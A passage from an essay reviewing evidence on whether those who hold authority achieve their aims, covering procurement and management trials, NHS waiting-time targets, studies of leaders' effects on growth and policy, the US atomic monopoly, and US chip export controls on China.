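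In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the accountants had real authority over purchases, and their aims differed from the government's. Rajasthan's local health officials had the same kind of power over nurses' attendance. A government that wants cheaper paper or more nurses at work has to find out which level of its hierarchy is causing the problem. If it is the supervisors, strengthening supervision will make the problem worse. Autonomy worked in Punjab for goods whose price and quality other people can check, so the trial gives no reason to expect the same result when officials buy complicated weapons or hire consultants.

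### Management advice in Indian textile plants

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) studied large family textile firms near Mumbai, where a few male relatives made nearly all the important decisions. The owners had few of the political problems of a ministry. Yet many of them ran factories with rubbish on the floor, kept no systematic record of defects and did not know how much yarn they had in stock.

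Seventeen of the 66 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. International consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant. They then spent four months helping managers in 14 randomly chosen plants adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording machine breakdowns and meeting daily to discuss quality. Productivity in these plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the comparison plants. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the changes raised yearly profits by about $300,000 per plant, while the consultants would have charged about $250,000 at market rates.

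The owners had both the authority and a strong financial reason to make these changes earlier. Many had not heard of the practices or did not believe the practices would be profitable. Some thought their quality was good enough because they made a profit and their competitors had the same problems. Unlike the distant planners Hayek worried about, who lack local knowledge, these owners walked through their own factories, but they were still mistaken about what would make them money. Outsiders with general expertise could help them because many of the practices worked in much the same way in every plant.

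Directors who knew which orders to give still did not keep all the practices in place. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a return visit in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used far more of them than the comparison plants. Managers most often blamed the departure of key staff and the directors' lack of time.

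The sample was small, and the owners had volunteered. A firm whose owner refused advice might have had more to gain from it, or might have ignored the consultants. The trial shows that better management can raise productivity, but not that someone who bought one of these firms would have known what to change.

### Waiting-time targets in England

In 2000 some patients of the English National Health Service (NHS) still waited more than 18 months for a planned operation. Like the imaginary minister, the government ordered shorter waits. It set a maximum wait and lowered it each year, reaching six months at the end of 2005. From 2001 it also gave hospitals a yearly public rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of hospitals with no stars risked dismissal, and critics called the regime "targets and terror". In the first year twelve hospitals received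 no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

Waits fell, but the government had also greatly increased health spending, so the targets may not have caused the fall. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, where the health service also received more money but the government did not publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland after the regime began. A later study by the same team, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), looked for damage elsewhere, such as less work on activities without targets or worse health among patients leaving hospital, and found little sign of it.

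The targets likely shortened waits, given the timing of the fall and the comparison with Scotland. But two countries are a small sample, and England introduced other changes in these years, including contracts with private clinics. The targets are still probably the clearest case in this section of a national government getting roughly the result it wanted.

But part of the recorded success was false. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) collected evidence of gaming from auditors, inspectors and a parliamentary inquiry. Government auditors found that nine hospital trusts (the public bodies that run NHS hospitals) had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling follow-up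 appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director estimated that at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight as a result.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Many had missed this target for years, and their recorded performance improved sharply once the target counted towards the star ratings. Some services recorded implausibly many responses just under eight minutes and very few just over. Staff could produce that pattern by driving faster, but also by changing the recorded times, starting the clock late or reclassifying calls as less urgent. The pattern fits the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but some of the improvement was probably real, because altering times just above the limit could not account for all of it.

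Emergency departments had to treat and then discharge or admit patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% compliance, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had stayed four hours or less. Patients may have misremembered, but some hospitals also made their figures look better, for example by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready to start the four-hour clock.

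The four-hour target produced false records, but Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2021) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that it also saved lives. They compared the actual distribution of waits with the one they would have expected without the target. Affected patients waited about 19 minutes less. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital, apparently to meet the target, which raised costs. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, and the three economists attribute most of this to the shorter waits. Their findings depend on an estimate of what waits would have been without the target, but hospitals cannot easily falsify deaths.

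The English government therefore shortened waiting times, as it intended, but its figures exaggerated the improvement. Bevan and Hood thought it could have reduced the gaming with independent audits and less predictable measures. The government both set the targets and judged whether the health service met them, so it had little reason to look hard for bad news about its own policy.

Targets did not keep waits short permanently. England later required that 92% of patients on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks since referral, but it has missed this standard every month since early 2016. Demand had grown faster than the number of staff and beds even before the Covid-19 pandemic made the queues much longer. Ministers can threaten managers into using operating theatres better, but they cannot increase the number of anaesthetists that way.

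### Why some orders held

People who disliked the policies could weaken them without openly refusing to carry them out. Local officials in Rajasthan excused absences, and a union in Kenya persuaded the government to change what a temporary contract meant. English hospital managers also disliked their targets, but they had no authority to exempt themselves, and the minister could dismiss them individually. They could still alter records, so the targets produced both real improvement and false figures.

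The English government also made waiting times a priority and kept up the pressure for about five years. Rajasthan's administration had less reason to persist. Many villagers used private healers and did not expect much from the public health centres, so few complained when the nurse was away. Since nobody outside the administration wanted the penalty enforced, officials could easily please their staff by not enforcing it.

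The successful programmes also targeted things that were fairly easy to describe and check, such as a teacher's presence or the price of a ream of paper. None of the trials tested whether a government could mandate something like curiosity in the classroom, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict to be more difficult. Even attendance does not guarantee the intended result. The photographed teachers' pupils learned more, but a nurse's attendance does not improve health if no patients come.

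This explanation comes from comparing a few programmes whose results were already known and which differ in many other ways. The Kenyan trial is the strongest evidence for it, because it changed who ran the programme while holding the contract constant. Broader data also support it. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) compared results from hundreds of evaluations of development programmes and found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by NGOs or academics, even after allowing for the size of the study. Governments may take on harder cases, so weaker control may not explain the whole gap.

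### From small trials to boards and governments

The subjects in the main versions of the card game earned about $35 for an hour's work, and nobody could take the principal's authority away. A company director stands to gain or lose far more, has years of experience and can ask for advice, which might make costly mistakes less common. But people who become directors or ministers have usually competed for the position, so they may value deciding more than the average student does. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium for keeping control grew with the stakes in their experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that larger sums would remove it.

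Boards and cabinets also decide as groups. In related experiments, teams that agreed easily put much less extra value on making the decision themselves than individuals did, often close to none, while teams that quarrelled put a very high value on it. A divided board might therefore keep a decision it would do better to delegate, but this is a long extrapolation from students who had just met.

Trials of single programmes involve real jobs but leave most of the surrounding system unchanged. The buyers in Punjab worked under the same laws and bought from the same suppliers as before. If every government office in Pakistan gained the same autonomy, suppliers might learn to exploit it, or officials might find ways to take bribes that the experiment was too short to reveal. Kenya's union ignored small trials but reacted to a national reform. The length of a trial also matters, since the Rajasthan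 scheme would have looked like a clear success if it had been evaluated after six months.

Very few of these studies compare one holder of power with another who might have held it instead. The Kenyan trial comes close by comparing a ministry with an NGO, but the two had different powers and opponents. The star ratings show what a minister's office could do to waiting times, but not whether another minister with the same budget and power to dismiss managers would have achieved the same.

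## Natural experiments on whether leaders change results

Comparing ministers who have good records with ministers who have bad ones does not reliably show whether another minister would have done as well, because results also affect who stays in office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites evidence that American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and that coups are rarer when the economy is growing quickly. A leader may therefore stay in power for a long time because of prosperity they did not cause. Selection can also hide good leaders. If companies in trouble hire the best rescuers, those rescuers will have run many companies with poor results.

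Luck also makes it hard to tell whether a leader changed results. In 1945 Adam Walsh had the best first season of any coach in the National Football League (NFL), after adjusting for the strength of his opponents, but his second season was mediocre. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and 62% of these produced at least one first season as impressive as Walsh's. With fewer than five seasons of results, Berry and Fowler could not distinguish any NFL coach from a lucky one. Many politicians leave after a single four-year term.

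A leader's accidental death changes who is in charge for reasons unrelated to performance. A very close election does nearly the same, because chance largely decides the last few hundred votes. Luck also affects the results that follow a change of leader, so researchers pool many cases and test whether results changed more than they usually do.

### National leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken looked at leaders who held office in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They found 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries had suitable data on economic growth. They left out assassinations because these may be a response to conditions in the country. For each death, they compared average yearly growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

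Growth fluctuates anyway. If it varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of about 2σ²/5 even when leaders make no difference. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than expected. Jones and Olken attribute the excess to differences between the dead leader and the successor. If leaders' effects on growth are independent and have a standard deviation of θ, then

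2θ² = 0.31 × 2σ²/5.

σ is about 6 percentage points, which makes θ about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to yearly growth. After ten years, an economy that grows at 3.5% a year is 16% larger than it would have been at 2%.

The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would occur 1.7% of the time according to one of Jones and Olken's tests and 5.7% according to the other. When they also skipped the first two years after each death, to exclude any disruption, the figures rose to 17% and 7%.

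The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, θ was about 2.1 points, while growth after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders changed no more than usual. The effect was particularly clear for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

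With only 22 deaths, Jones and Olken could easily have missed a moderate effect in democracies. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a statistically significant one. They also found that average growth during a leader's tenure, the figure people most often quote, is largely useless for judging that leader's contribution.

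Berry and Fowler also object that a leader's sudden death may disrupt an economy no matter who takes over. But disruption should lower growth, and Jones and Olken found that average growth hardly changed after leaders died and rose slightly after autocrats died. Unreliable growth figures may be a bigger problem. Autocracies tend to overstate growth, and if a new ruler exaggerates more or less than the last one, the difference will look like the new ruler's effect on the economy.

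### Testing leaders against shuffled terms

Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses all leaders instead of only those who died. They calculate how much of the variation in growth the leaders' terms appear to explain. The figure is usually high, because any way of cutting a country's history into blocks will match some of its booms and slumps. They then repeatedly shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term, and recalculate the figure each time. If the real terms fit better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the leaders probably made a difference.

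| Leaders | Outcome | Variation the real terms explain | Average for shuffled terms | Share of shuffles that fit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| US governors | Growth in state revenue | 43.2% | 15.2% | under 0.1% |
| US governors | Growth in income per head | 16.6% | 15.4% | 24% |
| US mayors | Growth in employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 43% |
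| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41% |
| NFL coaches | Winning | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches | Winning | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

Mayors seem to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth, but random terms explain just as much. National leaders explain more of the variation in economic growth than random terms do, and a one-standard-deviation difference between leaders is again estimated to change growth by about 1.5 points. Berry and Fowler describe this as 24% of the variation because 1.5 is about a quarter of 6, the standard deviation of growth in points. Statisticians usually compare squared deviations, which puts the share at only about 6% (1.5² ÷ 6²). Most of the variation in annual growth therefore has other causes.

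They found an effect of about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies but, like Jones and Olken, little sign of one in countries that were always democracies.

A job can fail the test and still be important. Passengers notice little difference between qualified airline pilots, but they would notice an unqualified one. Leaders will also look interchangeable if elections or hiring committees let through only candidates of similar quality, as Mukunda thought happened at General Electric.

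### Chief executives

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved from one large American company to another. They found that managers differed in, for instance, how much they invested or borrowed, and that these differences carried over to their next company.

Berry and Fowler think this kind of study overstates the effect of managers. Its method allows for random yearly fluctuations but not for trends that last several years, so a manager who arrives at the start of a good stretch gets credit for it. They applied their own test to the nine outcomes of greatest interest in Bertrand and Schoar's study, using data on nearly 600 American companies. Only one, company cash holdings, passed the usual 5% threshold. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass by luck (1 − 0.95⁹).

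Morten Bennedsen and two co-authors studied Danish companies whose chief executives spent time in hospital, which let them avoid the question of who gets hired. The absences reduced profitability and investment, while hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect on performance.

These results are compatible, because a company can suffer badly without a chief executive and still do about as well under any of the people it might have appointed. When the usual chief executive is in hospital and nobody has properly taken over, the effect on the company reflects the value of having someone in the job. Berry and Fowler instead compare one chief executive with the next.

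Sports coaches made a clearer difference than politicians or chief executives. In *Leadership and Organizations*, Alston, Alston and Mueller (2021) expect a change of leader to have more effect in organisations with a narrow purpose, where decision rights tend to be concentrated, which may explain the difference. For example, a football coach can change the line-up for the next match, but few governors can reorganise a school system that quickly.

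### Close elections and government policy

A party may win a city because the voters there already want its policies, so comparing Democratic with Republican cities is a poor way to learn what the parties do in office. Close elections allow a fairer comparison because a city where the Democrat got 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one where the Democrat got 49.5%. If cities that Democrats narrowly won later differ sharply from those they narrowly lost, the difference is likely to come from who won.

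Ferreira and Gyourko (2009), in *Do Political Parties Matter?*, used this method on American mayors. An earlier version of the study covered 4,543 elections in 413 cities between 1950 and 2005, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The mayor's party had no effect on the size of city government, how it divided its spending, or crime. Ferreira and Gyourko found most support for the explanation that neighbouring places compete for residents. A mayor who raises taxes for services that residents do not want may lose those residents to the next suburb.

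Later studies disagree about whether a mayor's party affects housing supply. de Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw (2023) found that electing a Democrat increased multifamily housing construction. Ferreira and Gyourko (2023), in *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, found no effect on either single-family or multifamily housing. Both studies used close elections, so the choice of method does not obviously explain the difference.

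State governments have more freedom than cities. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2017), in *Incremental Democracy*, scored how liberal or conservative each state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014, using data on nearly 150 policies, including abortion rules and welfare payments. They then compared states where a Democrat barely won the governorship with states where a Republican did.

Democratic governors made state policy only slightly more liberal. In recent decades, electing a Democrat instead of a Republican has raised the share of policies on which a state takes the liberal option by about half a percentage point, and monthly welfare payments by $1 to $2 per recipient family. For 2010, Caughey and colleagues had data on 45 yes-or-no policies, such as whether a state capped greenhouse gas emissions, so half a percentage point is less than a quarter of one policy. By comparison,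 Massachusetts took the liberal option on 77% of those policies and Mississippi on 17%.

The effect was also about the same size four years after the election as one year after. Caughey and colleagues suggest that voters may be counteracting it, since a party that wins the governorship typically loses seats at the next legislative election.

Averages like these cover very different cases. In 1948 Ohio's Democrats won the governorship and both houses of the legislature. Their governor, Frank Lausche, was a fiscal conservative who proposed spending cuts, and the legislature did not pass the ban on racial discrimination in employment that he supported. After North Carolina's Republicans won full control in 2012, they cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion. Party control had almost no effect on policy before the 1980s and has had more since,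 especially in states where the two parties' legislators are further apart ideologically.

An index of 150 policies may also make large changes look small, because most policies stay the same whoever wins. In *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, Grumbach (2018) examined 16 issue areas separately and found that state policies had grown further apart since the 1970s, including on taxes and abortion rights. To someone who needs an abortion, one changed law can matter more than the other 149 policies. However, not all of this divergence comes from changes in party control. Research by Caughey and Warshaw, described in Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, found that state policy gradually follows public opinion, and that changes in the governing party account for only a fraction of this.

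### From policies to results

In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein (2020) asked whether changes in party control affect people's lives. They collected 47 measures of conditions in American states, covering areas including the economy, education, crime, health and the environment. States run by Democrats differed from states run by Republicans on many of these measures. But when Dynes and Holbein looked at close elections and at changes in party control over time, they found that which party held power had almost no effect on any of these areas two to four years later. This was true even when one party controlled the whole state government or had held power for a long time.

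Berry and Fowler found a similar contrast among individual governors, who affected how much their states raised in revenue and received in federal aid, but not income or employment. In American states, then, who holds power affects decisions more than it affects results. A governor can veto a budget, but employment in the state also depends on interest rates, federal spending and what companies elsewhere decide to build.

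One explanation for part of the contrast is that the policy changes were small, so their effects would be hard to detect even if the policies worked. Suppose a 10% rise in school spending would lift average test scores by 2 points, and a new governor raises spending by 3%. The expected gain is 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from other changes if those move the state's scores by 3 points from year to year. The findings therefore do not show that state policies are useless. England's waiting-time targets changed managers' incentives much more sharply, and waits fell.

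Autocrats fit the contrast less well. Jones and Olken found that growth and inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. Policy data for these countries are poor, with tariff figures available for only 16 of the 57 deaths, so Jones and Olken may have missed the decisions that mattered. It would be unwise to assume that results barely depend on who holds power when nobody can restrain that person.

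Critics can also object to how the state studies measure results:

- Two to four years is a short time. A better primary school may not affect earnings for twenty years. Dynes and Holbein chose this period because it is when voters have to judge a government, and their results leave slower effects open.
- Close elections happen where the parties are evenly matched, and a governor who barely won may be unusually cautious. This seems a minor problem for policy, at least, because Caughey and colleagues also analysed all state governments and found that parties got little more from larger majorities.
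- Comparing parties can hide differences between people. If half of Democratic governors reduce crime and the other half increase it, the average effect of electing a Democrat is zero. Berry and Fowler found that individual governors did affect property crime, and that party explained almost none of this.
- Broad measures can miss specific effects. Dippel (2019), in *Political Parties Do Matter in U.S. Cities ... For Their Unfunded Pensions*, found that city employees' pension benefits grew faster under Democratic mayors while contributions fell behind. The cost of such a promise may not appear in the city's spending for decades.

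### Whether leaders got what they wanted

The studies of national leaders show that growth differed under different leaders, not that the leaders got the results they wanted. Jones and Olken's test treats a fall in growth as just as much evidence of a leader's influence as a rise. If ten rulers all wanted faster growth, and five raised it by 2 percentage points while the other five lowered it by 2, the test would detect a strong effect of leaders, even though half of them got the opposite of what they wanted.

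Machel presumably did not want Mozambique's economy to shrink by 7.7% a year. Other rulers may care more about a war, an ideology or staying in power than about growth, and some may not know how the economy is doing because their officials hide bad news. The growth figures don't distinguish these cases. The studies of deaths in office support only the weakest of the three claims about holders, that they make a difference.

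Sport is easier to interpret because every coach wants to win. Some coaches are better at it than others, so the difference between them is in how well they achieve a shared aim. But every win is another team's loss, so teams will win half of their matches on average, however skilful their coaches become. A good coach therefore helps a team only if its rivals have worse ones.

Dynes and Holbein's measures also include things that nearly every politician wants, such as more jobs and less crime. Their results show that, within a few years, neither party achieved noticeably more than the other would have in its place. This does not show that governments fail to achieve these aims.

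The study by Caughey and colleagues comes closest to testing intention, because politicians' votes are a rough guide to what they want. Each party moved policy in the direction it favoured, which supports the second claim, that holders move results the way they intend, at least if the result is the policy itself. But the changes were small. Democrats and Republicans in similar offices differ in their voting records by one to four standard deviations, while the effect of party control on policy, measured in the same way, is nearly a hundred times smaller. Caughey and colleagues warn that the two scales are not fully comparable, and politicians sometimes vote for things they never expect to enact. Even if the true ratio were ten to one, though, a party that won a governorship would get only a small part of what it votes for.

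## States that controlled a powerful technology: atomic weapons and advanced chips

A new governor has to work with a legislature and compete with neighbouring states for residents and employers. The United States had much more exclusive control over atomic weapons between July 1945, when it tested the first one, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Since October 2022, the United States has also tried to stay ahead in AI by denying China the most advanced computer chips. The US government was one of the most powerful in the world both times, but its rival could decide how to respond.

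### What American leaders wanted from the bomb

President Harry Truman's first aim was to end the war with Japan quickly. Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had attacked Japanese forces in the meantime, and historians still disagree about how much each event contributed, but Truman got the result he wanted.

After the war, American leaders hoped for Soviet concessions in Europe. They also wanted international control of atomic energy, and a long lead over the Soviet Union until that control was in place. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, James Byrnes said a few weeks before becoming Secretary of State that the bomb might make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe.

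At a conference in London in September 1945, Byrnes pressed for more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the atomic bomb and conceded nothing. In December the Soviet Union agreed that two opposition politicians should join each government, which changed very little. By early 1948 Communists controlled both countries and had taken power in Czechoslovakia.

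Truman was very unlikely to bomb Moscow over cabinet posts in Bulgaria, and Soviet troops already occupied the region. The United States also had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Stalin also had reason not to give in, because doing so once would have invited more atomic threats. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had warned Truman in September 1945 that making a show of the bomb during negotiations would make the Soviet Union more suspicious.

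In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Transport planes supplied the city for eleven months until Stalin lifted the blockade. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished threats meant to deter an action from threats meant to compel one, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* explains. The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have deterred him from shooting at the planes. It deserves little credit for compelling him to lift the blockade.

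### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Inspectors might struggle to tell whether a country was using such a plant for peaceful or military purposes, but if only the authority could run these plants, any plant run by a country would be a violation. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations, adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the system was working.

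The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and agree on controls later. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

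Different terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. But the American aims also conflicted, because keeping the lead until controls were in place gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse them.

### How long the monopoly lasted

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. He had tried to secure that lead by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied or dominated. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, also gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which it copied. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

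The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without intelligence on the American one. Better security could therefore have lengthened the American monopoly by two or three years, but probably not to the twenty years Groves expected. Using the bomb also showed every government that such a weapon was possible.

### The scientists who wanted a say

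Some of the scientists who helped build the bomb had foreseen this. In June 1945 seven of them, at a laboratory in Chicago, wrote a report named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that other countries could build atomic bombs within a few years, so American safety would depend on an international agreement. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They recommended demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries.

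A committee advising Truman had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Its four scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered the alternatives and reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The officials who made the decision could therefore cite eminent scientists in support of it.

In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Groves kept it until 1 August, when Truman was abroad, and Truman apparently never saw it. Chicago's scientists were divided on how to use the bomb. In a poll of 150 of them, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan before full use, 26% preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, and 15% favored whatever use was most effective militarily.

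Szilard had done much to start the project. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Scientists like him had influence while the government needed their knowledge, but they never had the right to decide how to use the weapon. By the summer of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part, and the army could do without it. The Chicago scientists also lacked what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the bomb's use, because Truman had other informed advisers, who proposed what his officials already favoured.

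The scientists did better after the war, when they could campaign in public. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. But they still did not control weapons policy. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it a few months later.

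The arms race that Franck's committee had feared did follow. A demonstration of the bomb might not have prevented it, because Stalin already knew of the American project from his spies and had a small programme of his own.

### Whether nuclear threats work

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted only four years, so political scientists have studied longer periods. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help a country compel others, using 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, according to CNAS (2014). Nuclear-armed states were no more successful at this than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a demand tends to work when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out its threat without serious consequences for itself. A nuclear weapon is a poor way to capture territory, and using one could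 have severe consequences for the challenger.

In the same issue of the same journal, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that having more nuclear weapons than an opponent does help. Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. Suppose that a country which stands firm wins something worth *V*, unless there is a war, which costs it *C*. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the probability of war is no more than

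*V* / (*V* + *C*).

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 990, the country can accept a risk of 1%. If a larger arsenal would let it destroy more of the enemy's weapons and so reduce *C* to 490, it can accept 2%. An opponent unwilling to go above 1% would then have to give way.

The two studies test different things:

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons against states without | States with more nuclear weapons against states with fewer |
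| Cases | 200 threats meant to force a change | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises |
| Success | The target gives in to the demand | The state achieves its goals in the crisis |

Both results could be true, because a superior state might win crises mainly by defending what it already has, which Sechser and Fuhrmann would not count as compellence. Kroenig's 52 pairings also include only nuclear-armed states, so they leave out the years when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, although he reports the same pattern in a sample of all states.

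In a blog debate, Kroenig (2013) attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because some of their results seemed implausible. For example, nuclear-armed challengers did significantly worse than others in 10 of 29 statistical models in the appendix. A reader suggested this might be because weak states make threats only when the odds favour them, but Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled this out. A re-analysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that Kroenig's own result depends heavily on how researchers classify the cases and which statistical model they use.

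Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides neglect the disputes that never become crises. Suppose that when a nuclear-armed state makes 100 demands, 60 targets give in quietly and half of the other 40 give in after a public crisis. When a state without nuclear weapons makes 100 demands, only 20 targets give in quietly and half of the other 80 give in after a public crisis. A researcher who sees only the crises would record a success rate of 50% for both states, but the true rates would be 80% and 60%. The bias matters less for surprise threats, which give targets no chance to avoid a crisis.

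Another reason for the disagreement, according to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), is that nuclear crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which cases a researcher chooses. Ruiz and Preble (2026) go further in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, arguing that believers in superiority confuse deterrence with compellence. The statistics cover too few crises to settle this, but they suggest that any advantage in compelling others is too weak or irregular to be obvious, which fits Byrnes's experience in London.

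### Advanced chips

The United States never controlled the supply of uranium as completely as Groves wanted, but it has a stronger position in advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. The Netherlands and Japan, both American allies, export much of the specialised machinery that chip factories need. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

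The official purpose of the controls was to stop China from using the chips for military modernisation and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a broader aim a few weeks earlier. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI, and only secondarily about the chips.

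The United States has a very large lead over China in AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the centre has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first went on sale in 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

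Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's total output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the smallest circuits. Huawei's best chip of 2025 also depended on foreign parts, with processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

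### How China stayed close

China trails the United States by much less in AI than in its supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have lagged by an average of only seven months. The gap closed only briefly, if at all, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated it as closed, but American companies had stronger models on the way, and a joint American and British assessment found K3 well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks.

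China got some of its chips illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also used American chips abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Unlike smuggling, this exploited a gap in the original rules, which covered the export of a chip but not its use over the internet.

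Developers can also learn from American models without acquiring chips. In distillation, they train one model on a stronger model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026) describes how distillation spread from academic experiments to industry. In one project, Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

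The controls also gave Beijing a stronger reason to replace American chips, and it has pushed companies to buy Chinese ones. But China wanted self-sufficiency well before 2022. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that the government has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for its semiconductor industry. The controls probably sped up the shift to Huawei's chips but did not start it.

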